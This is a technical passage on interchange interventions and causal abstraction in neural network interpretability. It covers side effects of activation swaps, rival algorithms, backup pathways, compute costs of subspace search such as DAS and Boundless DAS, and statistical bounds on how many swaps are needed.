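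A swap between networks introduces errors from the map as well as unusual combinations. Balogh and Jelasity's detectors could distinguish most activations produced by stitching maps trained on task loss from natural ones. One can still apply Liu and Chen's check to the receiver, because it needs only the receiver's later layers and natural runs.

### Side effects on other concepts

A swap can change other concepts along with the intended one. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark, *RAVEL*, to measure this. One part covers 3,552 cities with six attributes each: country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. Suppose a subspace seems to hold a city's continent. Copying its value from a sentence about Tokyo into "Paris is in the continent of" should change the answer to "Asia", but copying it into "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French".

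The benchmark gives each subspace two scores. The cause score is the share of swaps after which the targeted attribute takes the source's value. The isolation score is the share of swaps after which an untargeted attribute keeps the base's value, averaged over all untargeted attributes. The disentanglement score is the average of the two. Huang and colleagues tested the subspaces on cities or question templates that they had not used to find the subspaces.

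Ordinary DAS, whose training rewards only the intended effect, found a subspace for the continent in Llama2-7B, but swapping it also changed the time zone 62 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues then added a loss that penalises changes to the other attributes, which raised the disentanglement score from 56.5 to 60.1 percent on new cities and from 57.3 to 65.6 percent on new templates. This score averages the cause and isolation scores, so even a swap that does nothing would get about 50, with a cause score near 0 and an isolation score near 100. The two scores are therefore more informative separately. Larger subspaces generally raised the cause score and lowered the isolation score.

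Even with the extra loss, no method could separate country from language or latitude from longitude. All five methods that learned from labelled examples struggled with the same pairs, which suggests that the model itself links these attributes. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark, found a similar difficulty in Gemma-2 2B. Copying the whole activation failed to isolate a city's country, with an IIA of around 50 percent or less. DAS did well in the middle layers, but country was the hardest attribute for all five methods tested. *SAEBench* (2025) applies the same pair of scores to sparse autoencoders, for example by testing whether an edit can make the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that its residents speak French.

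Whether a change counts as a side effect depends on the high-level model. In the model *MIB* uses, the city determines the continent, the country and the language separately, and the question determines which one to report. If a network instead computes the continent from the country, then changing the country to Japan should also change the continent to Asia, but an isolation test would count this correct change as a side effect. A low isolation score can therefore mean that the subspace is too broad, or that the network connects the concepts in a way the high-level model leaves out.

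Checking that a feature correlates with only one concept does not replace testing it by intervention. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, labelled sentences for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and looked for the corresponding features in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most features responded to only one concept, but steering the best feature for a concept often changed several concepts. Even two features whose effects hardly interacted could each affect more than one concept.

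With two networks, the experimenter writes the sender's value for the continent into the receiver and then checks whether the receiver's answer about the language changes. Sadeghi and Becker measure side effects by the change in predictions on unrelated text, which shows how much a direction disturbs the receiver but not which concepts it changes.

### Several algorithms that pass every swap

Swapping a variable tests what goes into it and what comes out, but not the steps in between. Suppose the sender computes S by adding x1 and x2 directly, while the receiver starts at x1 and counts up x2 times. Swaps of S work in every direction, although the two networks compute S differently. One could expose the difference by swapping the receiver's running count halfway through, but only if one already suspects that the receiver counts.

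Even one network can fit several incompatible algorithms. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows this with a network small enough for an almost exhaustive search. It has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler steps. For example, one can check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or one can check whether only the first is true or only the second is. For two candidate algorithms, the researchers tried every group of neurons that might carry the intermediate steps. They found 159 mappings with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

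Many mappings can fit partly because the task is so small. Two true-or-false inputs give only four cases, and therefore 16 combinations of a base and a single source, ignoring the small amount of noise in the inputs. The median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, and fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction stopped being significant after four functions.

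These counts come from tiny networks, and nobody can enumerate the mappings in a language model. Larger networks can be tested on many more inputs, which helps separate rival algorithms, but they also have many more places where a mapping might fit. The paper argues that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should explain why.

A second algorithm that predicts the same results may not matter to someone who wants to control an output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* says that predicting and controlling behaviour can be good enough, but that researchers should state that goal explicitly. A second algorithm matters more when the claim is that two networks compute in the same way. If both networks fit algorithm 1 on the tested swaps, and one also fits algorithm 2, their shared score doesn't show which algorithm either network uses. An experimenter can compare the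 networks further by taking a variable that only one of the algorithms contains and swapping it in both.

### A second path for the same concept

Two networks can agree on every tested swap and still differ if one of them stores a second copy of the concept. Suppose the receiver stores S in two places, p and q, and adds the larger value to T, but the mapping covers only p. If the base has S = 2 and T = 4 and the source has S = 5, writing 5 into p gives 5 + 4 = 9, as predicted. If the base has S = 5 and T = 4 and the source has S = 2, writing 2 into p should lower the output to 6, but q still holds 5, so the output stays at 9. Tests that only raise S would therefore miss the difference.

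If every source in the test set has a larger S than its base, the IIA is 1.00 and the swaps don't reveal the second copy. Values read from p are also correct, so swaps back into the sender succeed. If the sender has only one copy, removing S from its site would ruin its answers, while removing p from the receiver would change nothing. So training that suppressed the mapped concept could change the sender's behaviour but not the receiver's, even though the concept passed the same swaps in both.

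Replacing p and q together gives the correct answer for every pair. If both copies lie in the same layer, DAS can find the direction they share. If q is in a later layer or at another token, a search over one site will miss q. The stepwise version of MAS handles copies at earlier tokens by swapping all of them, but only at one layer at a time.

In the XOR experiment, the search also found 85 different parts of the network that each computed XOR without the rest. In a network this small they must overlap heavily, so they are not 85 separate backups, but they do show that a part sufficient for a task may not be the only one. Removing a site that has a backup can look the same as removing a parasite, so the experimenter has to remove the site and its suspected backup together and check for an effect that removing either one alone did not have.

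### Effects missing from the high-level model

The experimenter checks only the outputs that appear in the high-level model. Suppose the signal in the digital thermostat fires the boiler, as the old relay did, but also closes the air vents, which the relay did not. An engineer whose model contains only the temperature and the boiler will force the signal on, see the boiler fire and accept the match without checking the vents. Isolation tests reduce the risk of missing such a difference, but they cover only the attributes that somebody thought to list.

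A missing cause can be just as hard to detect. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, trained networks on pictures of three coloured digits. If the first digit is below 5, the left of the other two decides the answer, and otherwise the right one does. The correct answer is 1 if the deciding digit is 5 or more. In the training pictures, large digits were close to red and small ones close to green. Some networks learned to use the colour and were 100 percent accurate on new pictures of the same kind. A high-level model based on the digits' shapes would omit colour, and swaps between such pictures would not expose the omission, as with Smith and colleagues' coloured digits.

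Khanzadeh and colleagues developed a method for choosing interventions that expose such differences. It starts with many candidate high-level models, repeatedly picks an intervention on which they disagree, such as recolouring one digit, and discards the candidates that predicted the wrong result. It stops when the remaining candidates agree on every allowed intervention. If one of the original candidates was correct, all the remaining candidates predict the results of those interventions correctly. The researchers checked every allowed intervention for 1,728 runs in which one of the original candidates was correct and found no exception.

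The guarantee fails if all the candidates share a mistake. In three of the networks, the pointer had a second route to the output that bypassed the internal unit the candidates relied on. Setting that unit had no effect, although every candidate predicted one. The method only ran interventions on which the candidates disagreed, and they all agreed about this unit. As a result, it gave a false guarantee in 97 percent of the runs with the wider range of interventions.

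Random interventions, chosen without regard to what the candidates disagreed about, were a better check, and twenty of them exposed 69 percent of these false guarantees. By Khanzadeh and colleagues' formula, detecting an omitted effect with 95 percent probability takes about 60 random interventions if the effect shows up in 5 percent of them, and about 3,000 if it shows up in 0.1 percent.

With two networks, an experimenter can also look for effects that the high-level model omits, without specifying those effects in advance. As in causal distillation, the experimenter makes the same swap within each network and compares their outputs directly, including parts that the high-level model doesn't predict. If the swap changes the tone of the sender's later text but not the receiver's, the concept has an effect in the sender that it lacks in the receiver. This comparison can find only effects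 that appear in the recorded outputs, on the prompts and in the contexts tested.

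## How much does the test cost?

Looking for second copies, omitted effects and rival algorithms takes more swaps, and so more computing time. But a swap takes less computing time than finding the subspace to swap. That search takes longer when there are more places where a concept might lie and more networks to compare. Someone also has to work out what each swap should do.

### Running the swaps

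A swap takes one run of the source input up to the site and one complete run of the base input. If the site is halfway through the model, that is one and a half passes. An experimenter who stores every input's activations at that layer can restart from there, so each further swap takes half a pass. The 2021 test of BERT on all ordered pairs of 1,000 examples could be run this way, with 1,000 runs to store the activations and then a million partial runs.

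Training a subspace adds a backward pass, which computes how the loss would change if each learned number changed. This pass only has to run from the output back to the site, because the network's weights stay frozen. Grant went through the 10,000 training swaps 1,000 times, for a total of at least ten million. One graphics card was enough because the networks' states had only 128 entries.

Each swap takes far more computation in a language model. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) aligned high-level models with Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter language model. For each alignment, they went through 20,000 pairs three times, making 60,000 swaps, which took about 1.5 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU).

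### Searching for the subspace

Alpaca's activations have 4,096 entries, so a rotation of them has 4,096 × 4,095 / 2 = 8,386,560 free parameters, one for each pair of entries. The rotation matrix holds 16.8 million numbers, and keeping its rows perpendicular during training requires several copies of it in memory. A subspace with 16 directions needs only 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers.

The experimenter usually has to repeat the search at many sites. With 32 layers and five token positions, there are 160 sites. At 1.5 GPU-hours each, testing one hypothesis about one concept takes 240 GPU-hours. Ordinary DAS also needs a separate run for each subspace size, so trying ten sizes would take 2,400 GPU-hours.

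Wu and colleagues introduced Boundless DAS to remove this search over sizes. Suppose a concept occupies the rotated coordinates between the boundaries a and b. Coordinate number i then takes a share mᵢ of its value from the source and the rest from the base, where

mᵢ = σ((i − a)/β) × σ((b − i)/β), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The number β sets how blurred the boundaries are. If a = 0, b = 100 and β = 50, coordinate 50 takes 53 percent of its value from the source and coordinate 150 takes 26 percent. With β = 0.1, coordinate 50 takes its whole value from the source and coordinate 150 takes none. Because the shares change smoothly as b moves, gradient descent can adjust b. Training starts with β = 50 and ends with β = 0.1. For the final test, the researchers round every share to 0 or 1. If the boundary shrinks to zero, the search has found no coordinates at the site that are useful to swap.

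A failed hypothesis takes as much compute to test as a successful one. Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms that Alpaca might use to decide whether a price lies between two limits, a task it got right 85 percent of the time. All their experiments together took about two weeks on 16 GPUs, or roughly 5,400 GPU-hours if the machines ran throughout. The two algorithms that compare the price with one or both limits reached an IIA of 0.90 and 0.86, against about 0.50 for a random rotation. The other two, which use the midpoint between the limits or treat the pair of limits as one variable, reached 0.70 and 0.72, against about 0.60 for a random rotation. The successful subspaces took up only 5 to 10 percent of the activation.

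Controls require more computation. The researchers ran the search on an untrained network of the same design, where IIA ranged from 0 to 0.69 depending on the token, compared with 0.66 for always giving the most common answer. When they changed the inputs or instructions, IIA for that alignment fell to zero, while the alignment in Alpaca still worked. For example, an Alpaca alignment learned with limits of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars worked equally well with limits of 2.51 and 5.51 dollars, without retraining.

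Boundless DAS still trains a full rotation, which limits how much of a layer it can cover. Ten tokens treated together would have 40,960 coordinates and a matrix of about 1.7 billion numbers, too many to train on one A100. Grant avoids this in an earlier version of the MAS paper by learning only the concept's own directions. The method starts from k random vectors and makes them perpendicular with the Gram-Schmidt process, which subtracts from each vector the parts that lie along the earlier ones:

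u_k = v_k − Σ_{i<k} (uᵢᵀv_k / uᵢᵀuᵢ) uᵢ.

Each result is then scaled to length one. In two dimensions, starting from (3, 4) and (1, 2), the first direction is (0.6, 0.8). The part of (1, 2) that lies along it is (1.32, 1.76). Subtracting that part leaves (−0.32, 0.24), which becomes (−0.8, 0.6) after scaling. The two scaled vectors are the adding network's directions for S and T. An experimenter who wants only S can stop after the first direction.

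In small counting networks this shortcut gave about the same IIA as full rotations. IIA was above 0.99 between the embeddings of different network designs trained on the Multi-Object task. Grant also used the shortcut to align a small recurrent network with an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which had to count "nut" tokens and answer with "seed" tokens. The shortcut made this comparison feasible, but the alignment did not succeed, with an IIA of only 0.400. The experimenter must also choose k again. Grant usually tried 16 and 32 and kept the better one, which takes two runs.

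Two networks with 160 sites each have 25,600 pairs of sites between them. It takes much less compute to search within each network first, which requires 320 searches, and then try to map only the best sites onto each other.

### What the search finds on a benchmark

*MIB*, the benchmark on which a city's country proved hard to isolate, also compares search methods on other variables. It tests every method on the same base and source pairs. Muratore and Mathis (2026) reprint its scores in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*. The table gives the IIA in percent for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. Each layer's score is from its best token position.

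| What the swap copies | Position of the right option, simple questions | Position of the right option, science questions | Carry in addition | City's continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) |
| A random subspace | 33 (33) | 33 (33) | 26 (26) | 62 (62) |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) |
| Selected neurons | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) |
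| A DAS subspace | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) |

DAS did best on all four variables. Sparse-autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons, even though the autoencoder has to be trained first. The random subspace scores 62 percent on continents because the question in half the pairs is about a different attribute, so the correct result is no change. Copying the whole activation at the best layer reached 100 percent for the letter of the chosen answer, a variable not in the table. That check needs no training, so it is worth running before any search.

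*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports a later competition on the same benchmark, in which teams substantially improved on these scores with methods that use nonlinear functions. Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps because a successful alignment is weaker evidence when the map is nonlinear.

They also show how much less compute a search now takes. They trained a subspace at two or three token positions in every layer, which took 52 to 96 runs for each combination of model and variable and 1,188 runs in all. The whole project, including preliminary experiments, used about 200 GPU-hours, so an average run took ten minutes at most. At that rate, 160 sites would take about 27 GPU-hours instead of 240. The comparison with 2023 is loose, because the runs used newer processors and often far fewer training examples. They also describe HyperDAS, a method that trains an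 additional network to choose the token position, which removes part of the search over sites.

### Comparing many networks

For n networks, stitching takes n(n − 1) maps and MAS takes n rotations. With ten networks, that is 90 maps or ten rotations, and an eleventh network adds 20 maps or one rotation. Invertible maps fitted directly to the activations work in both directions, so ten networks take 45 of them.

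Using one rotation per network reduces the number of maps, but not the number of tests. Ten networks have 100 kinds of swap, 10 within a network and 90 between networks, and each must be scored separately to find the worst direction. Grant compared only two networks at a time, so those experiments cannot show how much accuracy, if any, would be lost by using one rotation for nine partners instead of training a separate one for each.

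### How many swaps are enough?

An IIA measured on a sample of swaps is an estimate of the accuracy over all the swaps the experimenter might have drawn. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the two can differ. To be within a margin ε of the true value with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to run

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent swaps. At 95 percent confidence, δ = 0.05, and a margin of 0.05 needs 738 swaps. A margin of 0.02 needs 4,612 and a margin of 0.01 needs 18,445, since halving the margin quadruples the number. The swaps must be independent, so a million pairs made from 1,000 examples give much less information than a million separate pairs would.

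Picking the best of many sites raises the number of swaps needed further, because some site will look good by luck. With 160 sites, a simple correction divides δ by 160, and a margin of 0.05 then needs 1,753 swaps at each site, or 280,480 in all. The experimenter can avoid this correction by choosing the site on one set of swaps and measuring its IIA on 738 new ones.

The formula also assumes that the experimenter fixes n in advance. Someone who checks the score after every batch and stops when it looks good may be stopping on a lucky streak. Asiaee adapts two kinds of bound that stay valid however often the experimenter checks. The first is a wider version of Hoeffding's bound. The second works like a series of bets and needs far fewer swaps when nearly all of them succeed.

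Suppose the experimenter wants to show that the true accuracy is above 0.90. The bettor starts with a capital of 1, which each success multiplies by 1.05 and each failure by 0.55. If the accuracy were exactly 0.90, the capital would stay level on average, because 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. The chance of it ever reaching 20 would then be at most 1 in 20, so a capital of 20 is evidence at the 95 percent level that the accuracy is higher. Reaching 20 takes 62 successes in a row, and each failure adds about 12 to the number of successes needed. Asiaee's version, which adjusts the stakes as results come in, needs 64 swaps for a perfect match. The version of Hoeffding's bound that allows repeated checking needs 889.

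Asiaee tested the bounds on a network that recognises handwritten digits, using simplified copies of it as high-level models. One copy kept only the 256 units, out of 512 in a layer, whose activations varied most. The betting bound took 64 forward passes to show that this copy matched the original on at least 90 percent of swaps, while the Hoeffding version took 1,141. For 95 percent, they took 252 and 6,888. The reduction was similar for a set of 13 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete the sentences about John and Mary. The betting bound took 102 passes to show that these heads recovered at least 90 percent of the model's preference for the right name, and the Hoeffding version took 1,875.

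These results depend heavily on how the experimenter chooses the swaps. In each trial on the digit network, every retained unit had a fixed probability of being swapped. At a probability of 0.1, a trial replaced about 26 of the 256 units, and the simplified copy matched the original 99 percent of the time. At 0.5, it replaced about 128 units and the match fell to 69 percent. At that setting, neither bound could certify any of the 12 simplified copies at 90 percent. An IIA therefore means little unless the researchers report how they chose the swaps.

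The betting bound reduced the number of swaps needed, but drawing more swaps from the places where failures seem likely did not. Asiaee compared two such sampling schemes with plain random sampling, reweighting the results so that they still estimated the original average. To show that a poor copy's accuracy was below 70 percent, plain sampling needed a median of 88 swaps, while the two schemes needed 118 and 201. To show that a good copy's accuracy was above 90 percent, plain sampling needed 1,217 swaps, while the schemes needed 3,800 and 1,708.

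### Swapping several variables together

A high-level model with k variables has 2ᵏ − 1 combinations of variables to test, because each variable can come from the source or stay as it is in the base, and one of the 2ᵏ possibilities swaps nothing. Two variables give three combinations (the first, the second or both) and ten give 1,023. Testing each of the 1,023 to a margin of 0.05 takes 754,974 swaps, even without correcting for the number of tests. The number grows further if each variable may come from a different source.

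The joint swaps matter because two variables can each pass when swapped alone and still fail when swapped together, for example if only the combination activates a hidden pathway.

Random masks like Asiaee's sample combinations of variables to swap instead of testing them all, but what the average score measures depends on the probability of swapping each variable. With ten variables and a probability of 0.1, about 35 percent of trials swap nothing and another 39 percent swap a single variable. The average is then a weak test of joint swaps, and the trials that swap nothing pass whenever the high-level model predicts the network's ordinary answer. With a probability of 0.5, all 1,024 masks are equally likely and the average trial swaps five variables. Even then, the average can be high when one combination always fails.

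### Writing down the predictions

Someone has to write the program that supplies the counterfactual outputs for training. In the Alpaca experiment, the model had to say whether a price fell between two limits. One base had limits of 2.50 and 7.50 dollars and a price of 1.50, so the correct answer was no. The source had limits of 3.50 and 8.50 dollars and a price of 9.50. The swapped variable was whether the price is above the lower limit, which is false for the base and true for the source. Giving the base the source's value should change the answer to yes, because 1.50 is also below the base's upper limit. Once written, the program can produce any number of these outputs.

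The harder work is finding a task that the network can do and that someone can write the program for. Wu and colleagues tried mathematics, logic, question answering and code on several language models of the time, and mostly struggled to find tasks that had intermediate steps and that the models did well. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so it is easier to find tasks they can do, but there is still no short program for most of those tasks.

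Muratore and Mathis replace the program with something simpler, a list of the answers that the variable can lead to and a rule for how a swap should change the choice among them. The expected answer comes from the network itself. For example, suppose the options of a multiple-choice question carry the letters X, C, P and A, and the network gives C a probability of 0.70 and each of the others 0.05. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 0.82 for the second position and 0.06 for each of the others. If the network chooses the fourth position in a source question with the letters K, B, Q and D, swapping the position should make it answer the first question with A. The experimenter doesn't need to know the correct answer to either question and can pair questions at random.

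With the same amount of training, this method reached an IIA of 90.2 percent on the position variable in Gemma-2 2B, and DAS reached 91.7 percent. The test had 122 usable pairs, so the gap is less than two pairs. Hoeffding's margin for 122 pairs is about 12 points, although comparing both methods on the same pairs gives a more precise estimate. The results suggest that the methods perform about equally, but either could have a small advantage.

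On this task, the variety of sources mattered more than careful pairing. Shuffling which source went with which base in the hand-built pairs lowered the score by 0.07 points when the network supplied the labels, and by 1.34 points when the program did. Drawing sources from a smaller pool lowered it by 5.63 points. Random pairing can use all 383 suitable questions instead of 108, which brought the score to 90.8 percent, compared with 91.4 percent for hand-built pairs with the program's labels.

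The network's own answers can also be better evidence about it than correct answers are, because a swap should transfer what the network computed, even when that is a mistake. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces on 2,241 school science questions, of which Gemma answered about 80 percent correctly. They then tested pairs in which Gemma had answered the source question wrongly. After the swap, the base run took on Gemma's wrong choice in 85.9 percent of pairs when the subspaces were trained on Gemma's answers, and in 72.1 percent when they were trained on the correct answers.

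The experimenter still has to choose a variable and a rule, and a wrong rule can pass for any of the reasons a wrong program can. For the carry in addition, listing the two possible sums also requires solving the problem. For the attributes of cities, Gemma and Llama spread their probability over many answers, so the labels were poor, and the method did worse than DAS on all six combinations of model and attribute. The same approach could supply predictions for swaps between networks, using the sender's probabilities over its own options as the target for the receiver, but Muratore and Mathis ran each swap within a single model.
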